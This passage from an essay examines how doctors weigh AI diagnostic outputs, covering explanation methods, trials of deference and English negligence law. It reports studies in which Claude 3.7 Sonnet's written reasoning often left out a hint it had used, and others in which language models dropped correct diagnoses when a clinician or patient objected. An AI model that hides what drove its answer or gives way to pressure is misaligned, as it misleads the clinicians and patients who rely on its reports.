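| REFINe: correct diagnosis among the top three | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% |
| Chanda and colleagues: correct answers | 70.8% | 82.6% | 87.5% (calculated from their counts) |

In each study the doctors did better with AI than without it, and the AI alone scored highest. In Everett and colleagues' trial, though, the AI's lead over doctors with AI wasn't statistically significant. Their abstract gives the AI's score as 90 per cent instead of 87. In *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) pooled trials of this kind and found that adding a doctor didn't always improve on the AI alone. They call the evidence preliminary and highly uncertain.

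If doctors with AI get fewer cases right than the AI does alone, they must have departed from its correct answers more often than they corrected its wrong ones. In REFINe, doctors rarely abandoned a correct diagnosis after seeing the AI's suggestions, so most of the gap must come from correct suggestions that they didn't adopt. On written cases like these, the doctors would have done better to reject fewer of the AI's answers. This supports deferring to the AI, at least for doctors who have only the written case to go on.

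### Answering before the system does

One way to limit automation bias is to have the doctor record her diagnosis before she sees the system's. An early study, *Who Goes First?* (2022), found that people who did this when reading medical images agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion. Committing to an answer first may have made them harder to persuade.

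Everett and colleagues ran a randomised trial to test whether it matters when physicians consult an AI. One group could use the AI from the start. The other answered first using conventional resources, then gave the AI the case and their answers, read its assessment and decided whether to revise. Overall scores were 85 per cent in the AI-first group and 82 per cent in the doctor-first group, not a significant difference. But the AI-first group scored about 9 points higher on the final diagnosis and the next steps. Answering first didn't improve the physicians' decisions in this trial and may have made them worse.

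In the doctor-first procedure, Everett and colleagues instructed the AI to analyse each case independently before considering the physician's answers, but the transcripts suggested that those answers influenced its analysis anyway. The same influence is likely when a doctor types her own impression into the case history, and she can avoid it by leaving her diagnosis out.

Even in that group, scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after the physicians consulted the AI, and fell in 12. Some of the improvement may have come from looking at the case again. A more recent trial, reported in *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis* (2026), was designed to separate that effect from the AI's. All the physicians diagnosed five cases unaided and then reassessed them, one group using only the internet and the other using the internet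 and an AI system called RaDaR. Both groups got a second look, so a difference between them should come from RaDaR.

Recording the doctor's diagnosis first also lets researchers see what she thought before the system influenced her. PRAIM has this information for the scans that triggered an alert. The study of blood clots has only the radiologist's final report. If a radiologist saw no clot, noticed the AI's alert and changed her mind, her scan counts as an agreement. Disputes therefore probably occurred in more than 3.3 per cent of scans, and the uncounted ones are those in which the AI changed the radiologist's diagnosis.

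### Disputes that nobody has settled

Researchers usually learn who was right only if the dispute led to more tests, and a doctor who overrules a warning often orders none. In PRAIM, nobody yet knows how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts pointed to missed cancers. Eisemann and colleagues plan to look at cancers that appear over the following two to three years. In the Google study, which had 39 months of follow-up, the system had flagged a quarter of the cancers that surfaced between screenings in women whom human readers had cleared. But a cancer that appears two years after a scan may not have been there at the time of the scan, so even a long follow-up can't settle every dispute.

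Outside cancer screening, there is often no follow-up. *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine*, a systematic review, covers a study of 102,059 online primary care visits in which clinicians could see a list of diagnoses from an AI system. They chose a diagnosis from the list in 84.2 per cent of visits and something else in the remaining 16,000 or so. Without an independent diagnosis, the overall figure can't show who was right when they disagreed. It also doesn't show that the clinicians were right when they agreed with the system, since they had seen the list first.

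Experiments avoid this problem by using cases with known answers, but the researchers choose the cases and sometimes the advice, so the results can't show how often a real system is right when a doctor contradicts it. Dratsch and colleagues, for example, made 30 per cent of their later suggestions wrong. The same review describes a strep throat trial in which the advice was meant to be correct. Such experiments can still show how doctors respond to right and wrong advice.

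The studies also cover a narrow range of medicine. Most of the real patients had mammograms or CT scans. Most of the language-model trials used written cases in which someone had already selected the relevant facts, so those trials can hardly test the value of what only the doctor knows. The systems keep changing too. PRAIM's developers updated the AI models three times during the study, and GPT-4 was several generations old by October 2026.

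Few trials have measured whether patients ended up healthier. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (June 2026) reports on one that did. The generative AI tool improved the quality of clinicians' decisions but made no significant difference to patients' health in the short term. Many primary care patients recover whatever the doctor decides, so a trial there would need to be very large, or follow patients for longer, to detect the harm done by wrongly rejecting a diagnosis.

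## Whether an explanation helps the doctor decide

In many of the studies, doctors accepted some of the system's wrong answers and rejected many of its right ones. They might choose better if the system explained its answers. Holm's Explanation View calls for explanations mainly for the patient's sake, but a dermatologist who disagrees with a classifier needs one for a narrower purpose, to help her tell whether its report on this particular mole is right. A general account of how neural networks work wouldn't help her do that, and neither would an explanation that only made her feel better about relying on the classifier.

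An explanation can help the doctor decide only if it tends to look different when the report is wrong. Suppose that after seeing the classifier's report, the dermatologist puts the probability of melanoma at 0.43. The report comes with a heat map, a coloured overlay marking the parts of the photograph that most affected the score. She calls the map plausible if it highlights the mole and implausible if it highlights something else. The rates below are invented.

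| How often the map looks plausible | Probability of melanoma after a plausible map | After an implausible map |
|---|---|---|
| With 90% of correct reports and 80% of false ones | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| With 90% of correct reports and 30% of false ones | 0.69 | 0.10 |

Both kinds of map might look equally impressive on the screen, but with a biopsy threshold of 0.25, only the second kind can change what she does. An implausible map of that kind takes the probability well below the threshold.

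### How explanations are produced

Heat maps are the usual explanation for image classifiers. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 systematic review, covers 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. Grad-CAM was the most common method, used in 20 of them. It calculates how strongly the score for "melanoma" depends on each region of the network's last image-processing layer, then colours the matching regions of the photograph. Another method, occlusion, covers one patch of the photograph at a time and records how far the score falls. If covering the mole's lower edge lowers the score from 0.80 to 0.50, that edge appears bright on the map.

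Explanation methods that cover parts of an image and measure the change in the score can miss what drove the output. For example, a network might report melanoma if it detects either of two dark spots. When the software covers either spot alone, the other keeps the score at 0.80. The map then marks neither spot as important, although the output depends entirely on the two of them.

A surrogate model is a simple model that imitates a complicated one. The best-known method, LIME, makes many copies of the photograph with different patches blanked out, records the classifier's score for each copy, and fits a weighted sum of the patches to those scores. The patches with the largest weights are the explanation. The sum may imitate the classifier well for pictures close to this one and badly for others. The blanked-out copies also don't look like real photographs of moles, so the classifier's scores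 for them may be a poor guide to how it treats real ones.

A language model can write out its reasoning in steps before it answers, which researchers call a chain of thought. The steps can affect the answer, because the model generates each word from the words before it. Zohny (2025), in *Are ‘AI doctors’ becoming more transparent than human ones?*, calls this visible reasoning "reasoning transparency" and distinguishes it from insight into the model's internal workings. His example is AMIE, a Google system that writes out its clinical reasoning and cites guidelines. He reports that versions that reasoned this way made up facts 0.7 per cent of the time, against more than 5 per cent for versions that didn't.

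Written steps can improve an answer but may still leave out what decided it. Zohny cites 2025 experiments in which researchers at the AI company Anthropic slipped hints about the answer into their questions. When Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its written reasoning mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time. The words "probably benign" in a referral letter could also act as a hint. The diagnostic model might follow the letter, then write three sentences about the mole's border and colour without mentioning the letter. Zohny suggests that the guideline citations may deserve more weight than the appearance of careful reasoning, since a doctor can look them up.

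### Where the system looked and what it found there

Much of the criticism of medical explanations goes back to two articles from 2021. In one of them, *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*, Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues described an interpretability gap. If a system reports pneumonia and the heat map highlights part of a lung, the radiologist knows which area influenced the result but not what in that area did. It might have been cloudy tissue, the outline of the heart, or a texture no radiologist would use. People tend to fill this gap by assuming the system relied on what they would have looked for themselves.

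Suppose the dermatologist disagrees with the classifier about the mole, and the heat map is brightest along the border, which she considers regular. The classifier may have scored the border as irregular, in which case she might reasonably think it has made a mistake. Or it may have responded to a faint change of colour there that she overlooked. The map looks the same in both cases, so it doesn't help her decide whether to reject the classifier's diagnosis or reconsider her own.

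In *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, Boris Babic and colleagues objected to how developers produce explanations. A second algorithm supplies reasons for the first one's outputs after the fact, so the doctor may gain only an illusion of understanding. They wanted regulators to focus instead on whether systems are safe and effective.

Even a crude map can expose some faults. If it highlights only a pen mark beside the mole, the dermatologist has a good reason to discount the report. If it highlights the mole, she has much less reason to trust the report, since a wrong report could easily come with the same map.

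Other methods are meant to show what the system found as well as where. A counterfactual explanation is an altered picture that would have received the other label, such as the same mole with a smoother edge. A concept bottleneck makes the network first estimate features with familiar names, such as "irregular border", and then calculate the diagnosis from them. The dermatologist could then disagree with a particular estimate, though she still couldn't see how the network arrived at it. According to the 2026 review, participants in the largest study preferred counterfactuals to two older methods and understood them better. But the 118 participants weren't experts, and someone can understand an explanation without being able to use it to catch an error.

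### What heat maps do to decisions

In the best-known test of whether explanations protect doctors from a bad system, published in *JAMA* in 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues gave 457 hospital clinicians written cases of acute respiratory failure with chest X-rays. Some cases included advice from deliberately biased systems, one of which reported pneumonia whenever the patient was 80 or older. The biased advice lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points on its own and by 9.1 points with heat maps explaining it, a difference that was not statistically significant. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites the 9.1-point drop as evidence that explanations failed to help clinicians recognise the bias.

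Later studies haven't overturned this result, although the overall counts in the 2026 review look encouraging. Explanations improved understanding in 25 of the 33 studies that measured it directly, trust in 24 of 33, and decisions in 23 of 34. But some of those studies compared doctors who had both a prediction and an explanation with doctors who had neither, so the prediction alone may have produced the improvement. In one study that separated the two, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans without help, then with an AI system's prediction, then with the prediction and a heat map. Their accuracy rose from 82.5 to 87.7 to 88.5 per cent, and the last increase was not statistically significant.

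Only six of the 51 studies directly tested whether explanations stop clinicians from accepting wrong predictions. Two found that explanations helped, two found that they did harm, one found no effect and one had mixed results. In one of the studies that found harm, clinicians accepted 86 per cent of the predictions that the researchers knew to be wrong. In the other, 28 clinicians assessing breast cancer did worse as the explanations became more detailed. The 51 studies had a median of only 10 clinicians and, according to the review, 31 had a high risk of bias.

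An uninformative explanation can be worse than none. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes experiments in which 1,150 online participants tried to predict an image classifier's decisions. Participants who saw maps that marked eye-catching parts of the picture but had nothing to do with the classifier predicted its decisions less well than those who saw no map. These were laypeople, and experienced doctors might be harder to mislead. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) reports a dermatology experiment by Xu and colleagues in which explanations made lay participants more prone to automation bias, while experienced primary care physicians were better at resisting incorrect advice.

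Explanations may also help experienced doctors less. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) cites a 2023 study in which less experienced clinicians gained most from explanations and experts gained no significant benefit. It also cites a comparison in which radiologists did better with explanations that pointed to features of the image they were reading than with explanations based on typical examples. The kind of explanation evidently matters, so the neurosurgeons' result doesn't show that every kind is useless.

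### What written reasoning and citations do to decisions

Written reasoning has produced the most favourable result so far. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues randomly divided 101 American radiologists into four groups and gave each radiologist 20 published cases. One group worked without AI. The others saw a bare diagnosis from GPT-4, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The group that saw the reasoning scored 12.2 percentage points higher than the group without AI and 7.2 points higher than the group with a bare diagnosis.

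Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists to identify the model's errors, but their figures give this limited support. GPT-4 was right in 80 per cent of cases when it reasoned step by step and in 75 per cent when it gave a bare diagnosis, so the radiologists who saw the reasoning also had better advice. They still did better after a statistical adjustment for this difference. But the reasoning had no significant effect among cases where every version of the model was right or every version was wrong, though leaving out the other cases also made an effect harder to detect.

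Written reasoning doesn't seem to have helped radiologists catch errors. They adopted a wrong diagnosis 30.4 per cent of the time when it came with reasoning. With a bare diagnosis they did so 25.0 or 30.6 per cent of the time, depending on whether the few words that came with it were correct. They also followed correct diagnoses about equally often whether the reasoning was sound (90.8 per cent) or flawed (94.0 per cent). If they had been using the reasoning to check the diagnosis, they would probably have followed it less often when the reasoning was flawed. The list of five was worse, since radiologists adopted its first diagnosis 63 to 80 per cent of the time when that diagnosis was wrong.

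Citations are easier to check than reasoning. In Chanda and colleagues' study, the physicians judged whether each source CORA cited supported its answer, then decided whether to change their own. The table covers the 219 disputes in which one side was right.

| | CORA was right | CORA was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| At least one source seemed to support its answer | Physician switched in 93 of 121 (77%) | Physician gave up a correct answer in 15 of 23 (65%) |
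| No source seemed to support it | Physician switched in 17 of 50 (34%) | Physician gave up a correct answer in 2 of 25 (8%) |

CORA was right more often when a source seemed to support it, in 84 per cent of those disputes (121 of 144) compared with 67 per cent of the others (50 of 75). But the physicians reacted to the sources far more strongly than that difference justifies. They changed their answers in three-quarters of the disputes where a source seemed to support CORA and in only a quarter of the others, although CORA was usually right in both groups.

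By these counts, a physician who sided with CORA only when a source seemed to support it would have been right in 146 of the 219 disputes, while one who always sided with CORA would have been right in 171. So the citations helped to separate stronger answers from weaker ones, but not to identify the disputes in which the physician should have kept her own answer. The groups in which CORA was wrong are small, and physicians who already doubted an answer may have judged its sources more harshly, despite instructions not to.

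### Arguing with a language model

A dermatologist who disagrees with a language model can tell it why and see whether it changes its diagnosis. The more often it would also change its diagnosis if she were wrong, the less its agreement should reassure her.

*Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) measured both rates using 61 case records from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. It tested eight language models in 21 versions that differed in how much reasoning they did before answering. After a model chose a diagnosis, a simulated clinician argued either for the correct diagnosis against a model that was wrong, or for a plausible but incorrect one against a model that was right. Dividing the rate at which wrong models gave way by the rate at which right models gave way gives a likelihood ratio for the model's agreement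 with the clinician.

| Model | Gave way when the clinician was right | Gave way when the clinician was wrong | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100.0% | 97.0% | 1.03 |
| GPT-5 without extra reasoning | 86.4% | 45.7% | 1.9 |
| GPT-5 with extra reasoning | 26.3% | 6.2% | 4.2 |
| Qwen3-80B with extra reasoning | 11.9% | 6.6% | 1.8 |

Suppose a language model's report of melanoma brought the dermatologist's probability of melanoma to 0.43, and she then argues to the model that the mole is benign. If the model changes its answer as readily as GPT-4o, a change to benign lowers the probability only to 0.42, so she learns almost nothing. If it behaves like GPT-5 with extra reasoning, the same change lowers the probability to 0.15. But such a model rarely changes its answer, and when it doesn't, the probability rises only to 0.49, because it usually keeps its answer whether it is right or wrong.

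These rates come from simulated arguments about difficult published cases, so they are at best a rough guide to diagnosing moles. There is also no reliable way to argue with a model, because the effect of giving reasons differs between models. GPT-5 without extra reasoning accepted the wrong diagnosis 45.7 per cent of the time when given reasons for it, against 16.5 per cent when it was simply asserted. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rates were 42.9 per cent with reasons and 73.9 per cent without.

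The doctor can also influence a model before any argument starts, as the transcripts in Everett and colleagues' trial suggested. Lopez and colleagues gave models a case along with a clinician's list of possible diagnoses, and told them to do their own analysis. When the clinician's list lacked the correct diagnosis, the models listed it less often, by 5.4 percentage points on average and by 29.8 points for GPT-4o. When the clinician's list included the correct diagnosis, the models listed it 20.4 points more often, but some of that gain must come from copying.

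Lopez and colleagues recommend asking for the model's diagnosis first, at least with models that conform easily. They also found that a statement such as "I am not confident in my reasoning" recovered much of the lost accuracy in the three models they tried it on. If a doctor does share her diagnosis, stating it tentatively seems to harm the model's accuracy less than stating it confidently, even if she feels sure of it.

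Newer models still change their diagnoses when challenged, at least by patients. In *The Patient Is Always Right?*, Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on 1,391 cases. Another language model played a patient who described the symptoms and then objected to the diagnosis three times without adding any medical facts. In most conversations the patient claimed to have a particular disease that the case didn't support. The models changed their leading diagnosis to the disease the patient claimed 23.2 per cent of the time, and to something else another 19.5 per cent of the time.

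The models changed their leading diagnosis in 65.0 per cent of conversations when the patient expressed only mild doubt, without naming a disease. If a doctor wrote "Are you sure?" and got the same response, the new diagnosis would reflect her doubt and nothing about the mole. The two most recent commercial models in the study, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, adopted a patient's belief that was close to the correct diagnosis in only 10.7 and 15.7 per cent of conversations. But GPT-5.6 Luna dropped its leading diagnosis in 41.5 per cent of them, so counting only the times a model agrees with the user understates the problem.

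The study involved patients, and its models ran with extra reasoning switched off. The models may respond differently to doctors, and Lopez and colleagues' figures for GPT-5 suggest that extra reasoning can make a model much less likely to change its answer. Until someone has measured how a particular model responds to doctors, the answer it gives before seeing the doctor's opinion is better evidence than anything it says after she objects.

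### The case for seeing the reasoning

In *Critical Engagement*, Lim, Schaefer and Savulescu (2026) make the strongest case that transparency is worth having anyway. They argue that it helps doctors learn, whereas most arguments for it concern what doctors owe patients. If a doctor sees why a system made a recommendation, she can compare its reasons with her own and decide whether to change her mind. She may discover something she overlooked or a mistake the system made, and over time she should get better at her job.

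In their main example, a doctor plans one treatment and a transparent system recommends another, partly because of the patient's ethnicity. She looks into it and finds that people of that ethnicity more often have a genetic disposition to a certain disease. She hadn't considered this, so she changes her plan. She would have reached the same plan by deferring to an opaque system, but she wouldn't have learned about the disposition and might have missed it again in her next patient.

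Lim and colleagues see much the same stalemate as Grote and Berens when the system is opaque. They add that a doctor who defers without knowing what was wrong with her own judgement may give up some of her integrity. This seems less of a worry for the dermatologist, who can order a biopsy and still think the mole is probably benign. She is acting on her own judgement, because she is judging the report along with everything else.

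Lim and colleagues compare a language model that writes a justification for any recommendation to a rhetorician a doctor hires to defend all her decisions. If an equally convincing argument accompanies every output, right or wrong, the argument has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it shouldn't change the doctor's confidence in the output. Lim and colleagues count a system as transparent only if its workings are readable or a second model imitates them very closely. They don't claim that transparency is necessary for using AI in medicine, or that it always outweighs accuracy.

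They argue that the system's actual reasons are better than a well-made but invented justification, because only an accurate system's actual reasoning has a record of reaching correct conclusions. They apply this even to reasons that look absurd. If a system recommends palliative care partly because the patient likes badminton, the doctor might realise that badminton is a sign of an active life and ask him what he hopes to keep doing.

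An explanation that names badminton as a factor may start a useful conversation, but researchers tested the AI's whole calculation, and a doctor who reasons from badminton alone is no longer using it. The factor might also be an accident of the training data. Doctors tend to draw on the skin around moles that worry them, so a classifier could learn to treat pen marks as a sign of melanoma. An accurate explanation would reveal this, which is a point in favour of transparency, but it would only give the dermatologist a reason to discount the report and would teach her nothing about melanoma.

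The experiments don't refute Lim and colleagues, because a heat map or a chain of thought rarely imitates a system closely enough to meet their standard. By the same standard, favourable results such as the one with the 101 radiologists don't support them either. Lim and colleagues interpret Jabbour's result as a sign that clinicians need better training and clearer explanations, which could be right. They accept that sufficiently faithful explanations may be impossible for the systems most worth using. They also suggest that a second language model could describe the first system's workings in everyday language. Unless somebody tests how faithful those descriptions are, they may persuade doctors without being accurate.

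Doctors seem to like seeing an AI's reasoning. In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026), physicians highly valued systems that checked their first hypotheses and visibly corrected them. These results are about trust and preference, which can rise without any gain in accuracy. *AI Consilium* (2026) mentions a study in which explanations made physicians agree more often with the diagnoses they saw, although the explanations contained a fair number of errors. Lim and colleagues care most about doctors becoming more skilled over months or years, which would take a much longer trial to test than any of these.

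Part of their argument doesn't depend on explanations being faithful. If a language model's explanation is that the mole has a grey-blue area near its lower edge, the dermatologist can check. If she finds such an area and had missed it before, she has new evidence about the mole, whether or not the area affected the model's answer. She shouldn't then also give the model's answer full weight, because it may be based on the same area.

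If there is no such area, she should trust the report less, but it could still be right. The radiologists in Spitzer and colleagues' study saw some correct diagnoses with incorrect explanations. An explanation also helps in this way only when it involves features that a doctor can check. If a network detects something in a photograph that dermatologists can't see, as the retina network detected patients' sex, pointing to it won't let her confirm it.

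### Warnings and abstentions

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) says that most methods for curbing overreliance either help people understand the system or make them consider the evidence themselves. The second approach has some support in medicine. In the 2026 review, two studies found that explanations made doctors safer. One deliberately slowed the doctor down, and the other presented contrasting arguments, as lawyers do before a judge. But listing several diagnoses with a few lines of support for each may not be enough, since radiologists often followed the first diagnosis on GPT-4's list when it was wrong.

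A system could attach a warning instead of an explanation to outputs that are likely to be wrong, or it could abstain, which means giving no diagnosis. Suppose a classifier is right about 80 of 100 moles. If it abstains on the 20 with the lowest confidence scores, and these include 12 of its 20 errors, it is right about 72 of the remaining 80, or 90 per cent. The dermatologist doesn't have to interpret anything, and the clinic can check how well the method works by counting errors, which is much harder to do with explanations.

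Abstaining also has drawbacks. In this example the clinic loses eight correct diagnoses, and the eight remaining errors now come with no warning sign, which may make them more persuasive. A cautious system may also give no answer most of the time. CORA checks whether it has found enough evidence to answer, and only 45.5 per cent of the 4,855 exam-style questions that Chanda and colleagues tried passed that check. If it had given no answer to the rest, physicians would have had no help with more than half of the questions.

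A warning gives the doctor more information than an abstention, because she still sees the diagnosis and can give it less weight. In theory, that makes a warning always at least as good, but doctors may not weigh the diagnosis correctly in practice. The radiologists in Rajpurkar's experiment became less accurate when they saw an uncertain AI system's output. An abstention might be better for doctors who respond this way. A clinic could reasonably try both and choose the one that leads to fewer mistakes.

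Both methods need a measure of confidence that falls when the system is likely to be wrong, and a language model's stated confidence is a poor one. In Manoranjan and colleagues' study, models rated almost every leading diagnosis 4 or 5 out of 5. After a patient expressed mild doubt, they abandoned between 27 and 94 per cent of the diagnoses they had rated 5, depending on the model. If the dermatologist trusted any diagnosis rated 4 or more, she would reject almost none.

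Sometimes the problem is the image, and software can check image quality without estimating its confidence in a diagnosis. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* describes an experiment in which 20 operators each scanned the same five patients with ultrasound. The AI system's accuracy ranged from 40 to 100 per cent, depending on who did the scanning. The review recommends checking image quality, abstaining when the system can't support an answer, and letting doctors consult an expert. A message that the photograph is too blurred to assess would probably help the dermatologist more than a heat map of the blurred photograph, because she could take another one before the patient left.

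## What responsibility and the law require of a doctor who rejects the output

A doctor may want an explanation of an AI's output so that she can defend herself, even if explanations seldom help her tell correct outputs from wrong ones. She is answerable for her decisions, so a patient, a colleague or a court may ask for her reasons and blame her if those reasons are bad. It may seem to follow that she should reject any diagnosis she can't explain, because she couldn't answer for accepting it.

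Suppose a hospital offered the dermatologist a bonus for believing that a mole was benign. She would have a reason to want the belief, but no evidence that it was true. The prospect of having to justify her diagnosis can likewise make one conclusion more comfortable than another, but it doesn't change the probability of melanoma. It therefore gives her no reason to believe that the mole is benign, though it can give her reasons to act, such as by checking the photograph, taking a biopsy or writing down why she disagreed.

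She is answerable for rejecting the report too. If the mole turns out to be a melanoma, the patient will ask why she left it alone after a warning. Saying she couldn't see how the program worked is a poor answer if she knew how often its warnings were right.

She has to explain her decision, and she can often do that without explaining the output. If the patient asks why she wants to remove a mole that she thinks is harmless, she can cite the program's warning and its track record without describing the network's calculations. Her decision would be harder to defend if the output were her only reason for something drastic, such as major surgery, and no further test could confirm it. Holm's demand for an explanation is more convincing in that case.

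### What the patient may ask for

Bjerring and Busch think that a doctor who meets her obligation to follow superior systems will fail her patient by falling short of patient-centred medicine, in which doctor and patient are supposed to reach a state of "shared information, shared deliberation, and shared mind". If the system is opaque, she has little information to share about why it recommends what it does. Bjerring and Busch leave open whether medicine should restrict itself to transparent systems, hope for explainable ones that perform as well, or relax its ideals for the sake of accuracy.

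Muralidharan, Savulescu and Schaefer argued in 2024 that a doctor can justify a treatment to a patient only if it fits the patient's values and he can see that it does. They argued that knowing how the algorithm works wouldn't show him this. They describe a hypothetical "Justifiable AI" that would represent values explicitly, so that doctor and patient could use its output as a starting point for deciding together.

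If they are right, the dermatologist's failure to reconstruct the report matters less to her patient than it seems. He wants to know whether a biopsy makes sense given how much he cares about scars and cancer, and she can discuss that with him herself. The problem is worse with Dr Parker's program, because its recommendation may depend on a judgement about whether a bleed is worse than a clot, and her patient can't see that judgement.

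The ethicists Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm (not the Holm who defends the Explanation View) argue that patients should be able to contest an AI diagnosis. In 2020 they wrote that a patient would need information about the system's use of data, its possible biases, its performance, and the division of labour between the system and the staff. A hospital could supply most of this for ADAE without tracing any of the network's steps. The patient could use the same information to contest the doctor's decision to overrule ADAE, if its record on moles like his is better than hers.

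Ploug and Holm have also suggested that patients may have a right to withdraw from AI-assisted diagnosis. Bjerring and Busch think such a right might excuse a doctor from following a superior system. If the patient withdraws before the classifier runs, there is no report to reject. If he withdraws afterwards, the dermatologist has already seen the report. She can respect his refusal of a biopsy, but the refusal doesn't lower the probability of melanoma, and she shouldn't describe the risk to him as if she hadn't seen it.

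These arguments concern what a doctor owes her patient, so his view of a bad outcome matters. Suppose she dismisses a correct report because she couldn't have explained it to him, and his melanoma spreads. She owed him an explanation for his own benefit, so he could reasonably complain that she put his right to one ahead of his health. If she had told him about the warning, he might well have chosen the biopsy.

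### Negligence in English law

*Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (Berz, 2026) argues that an English doctor's duty of care does not currently include a general duty to follow AI recommendations, and that a machine's record of outperforming the average physician wouldn't alone create one.

A wrong diagnosis isn't in itself negligent. The patient must show that the doctor fell below the standard of a reasonably competent practitioner, and that this probably caused the harm. The Bolam test for that standard comes from a 1957 case in which a patient was severely injured during electroconvulsive therapy. His doctors had used neither relaxant drugs nor restraints, and practice on this varied at the time. The court held that a doctor isn't negligent if she follows a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts as proper.

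The Bolitho case of 1997 concerned a child who died after doctors failed to intubate him. The House of Lords held that the medical opinion behind a practice must also have a logical basis, so a judge can reject a practice that many doctors share. The defendants won both cases.

If many dermatologists leave flagged moles alone when they look harmless, Bolam gives some protection to a dermatologist who does the same. But if their only reason is that the system is opaque, a judge applying Bolitho could ask whether that is a logical reason to leave a mole with a 43 per cent chance of being melanoma. Berz cites a 1999 case, Marriott, to show that courts have found it indefensible not to refer a patient for available tests when the harm was unlikely but serious. None of these cases involved AI, so applying them to a classifier means predicting what judges would do.

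### Why a better record may not create a duty to defer

Berz thinks it wouldn't be enough for a claimant to show that a system outperforms the average doctor, because it may not outperform this doctor, or may not do so with this kind of patient. The point about the patient is sound, but the point about the doctor fits badly with the objective standard that Berz describes. English courts compare a doctor with a reasonably competent colleague, so they don't have to measure each defendant's skill. If such a colleague would have acted on the warning, it shouldn't matter that nobody compared the classifier with the defendant. A dermatologist of exceptional skill might have a better defence if she can show her own record.

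Berz also points to judges' reluctance to settle individual cases with statistics. In XYZ v Schering (2002), the court considered whether users of a contraceptive pill could prove that it had caused their cardiovascular injuries by showing that it doubled the risk. Doubling matters because if 10 women in a million would have the injury without the pill and 25 in a million have it with the pill, the pill accounts for 15 of the 25, so it probably caused any given one. Berz notes that this inference requires sound and complete data, and that courts also look for a plausible mechanism.

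But that dispute was about causation, where a court must decide what happened to a particular person. Whether a doctor acted reasonably depends on what she could have known when she decided. Before the biopsy, the dermatologist has only probabilities, whether from the classifier, a textbook or her own experience. Judges' doubts about statistical proof are therefore a weaker argument against expecting her to respond to a well-tested warning.

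Courts already weigh the probability and seriousness of a harm against the burden of a precaution. The American judge Learned Hand expressed this in 1947 as B < PL, meaning that someone is negligent if a precaution's burden (B) is less than the probability of harm (P) times its size (L). English law doesn't use the formula, though Berz thinks it makes the courts' reasoning explicit. If, as assumed earlier, a biopsy helps a patient with melanoma three times as much as it harms one without, and the probability of melanoma is 0.43, then the expected harm of leaving the mole is 0.43 × 3 = 1.29 and the expected harm of the biopsy is 0.57.

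Berz objects that opacity prevents such calculations, because nobody can estimate the risk in an individual case without access to the data, the algorithm or its calibration. She is right that poor information about a system would prevent them, but the hospital can measure error rates without inspecting the network, and the biopsy is worthwhile across a wide range of plausible rates.

A more persuasive argument concerns patients for whom the system is less accurate than its average. If a classifier does worse on dark skin, a general duty to follow it could improve overall results while harming dark-skinned patients. Berz rejects this trade-off. Her objection supports limiting any duty to follow the system to groups for which researchers have shown that it works. The objection would apply equally to a readable system with the same bias.

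Michael Froomkin, Ian Kerr and Joelle Pineau predicted the opposite in 2019. Berz quotes their view that once a machine is "demonstrably superior to human diagnosticians", American malpractice law will require its use in some areas of diagnosis. They feared that doctors would hand over diagnosis entirely and lose the ability to check the machines, so they wanted the law changed to keep physicians meaningfully involved.

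Both predictions could be right, since a duty to run a system isn't a duty to adopt its diagnosis. A court could find a dermatologist negligent for not using a classifier that every competent colleague used, and still accept her reasons for rejecting its output.

### Transparency before and after an output

Berz proposes two stages of transparency, each supporting a different duty. Before a hospital adopts a system, its doctors need to know what it is for, where its training data came from and where it performs poorly. Berz thinks doctors should normally use a system that has regulatory approval and the endorsement of a body such as the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which publishes clinical guidance in England. A doctor who doesn't would have to explain why. She might answer that the patient refused, or that his case lay outside what the system was designed for,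 but "mere unease" wouldn't be enough.

A doctor has a duty to follow a particular output only if she can understand, in clinically relevant terms, why the system made that recommendation. This applies even if the hospital uses the system lawfully and NICE has endorsed it. Berz thinks the law would otherwise separate responsibility from reasoned judgement.

Berz suggests that heat maps and surrogate models such as LIME could meet this second requirement, but the experiments described earlier make that doubtful. If a court accepted a heat map as sufficient, it could require a dermatologist to follow a report even though the map made her no better at spotting a wrong one. If the court insisted on an explanation that did help her, hardly any current system would qualify, and even a very accurate one might never create a duty to follow. Berz's suggestion that the display show whether the patient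 differs from those in the training data is more useful, because it gives the doctor a reason to trust the output more or less.

Berz doesn't extend the analysis to generative AI, so it isn't clear how she would treat a language model that writes a fluent justification for every diagnosis.

### Disregarding an output and following one

If any of Berz's conditions is missing, the doctor keeps her discretion and shouldn't be liable for reasonably declining to follow the output. But Berz also says that a doctor may have to engage with a confident recommendation from a validated system used as intended, and question it where appropriate. A dermatologist can reject the classifier's warning without being negligent, but if she dismisses it without considering it, she may have trouble showing that she took reasonable care.

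Following an output can be negligent too. In Berz's example, a system for detecting brain tumours misses one, the doctor orders no further tests, and the delay causes irreversible harm. Relying on a NICE-endorsed system would normally be reasonable, but less so if the doctor ignored its stated limitations or the patient's other symptoms. Berz thinks that when the stakes are grave and the system gives no discernible reason for its output, the doctor may have a duty to investigate further. If an examination or a laboratory test then confirms the output, she can rely on it even though its reasoning is still unclear.

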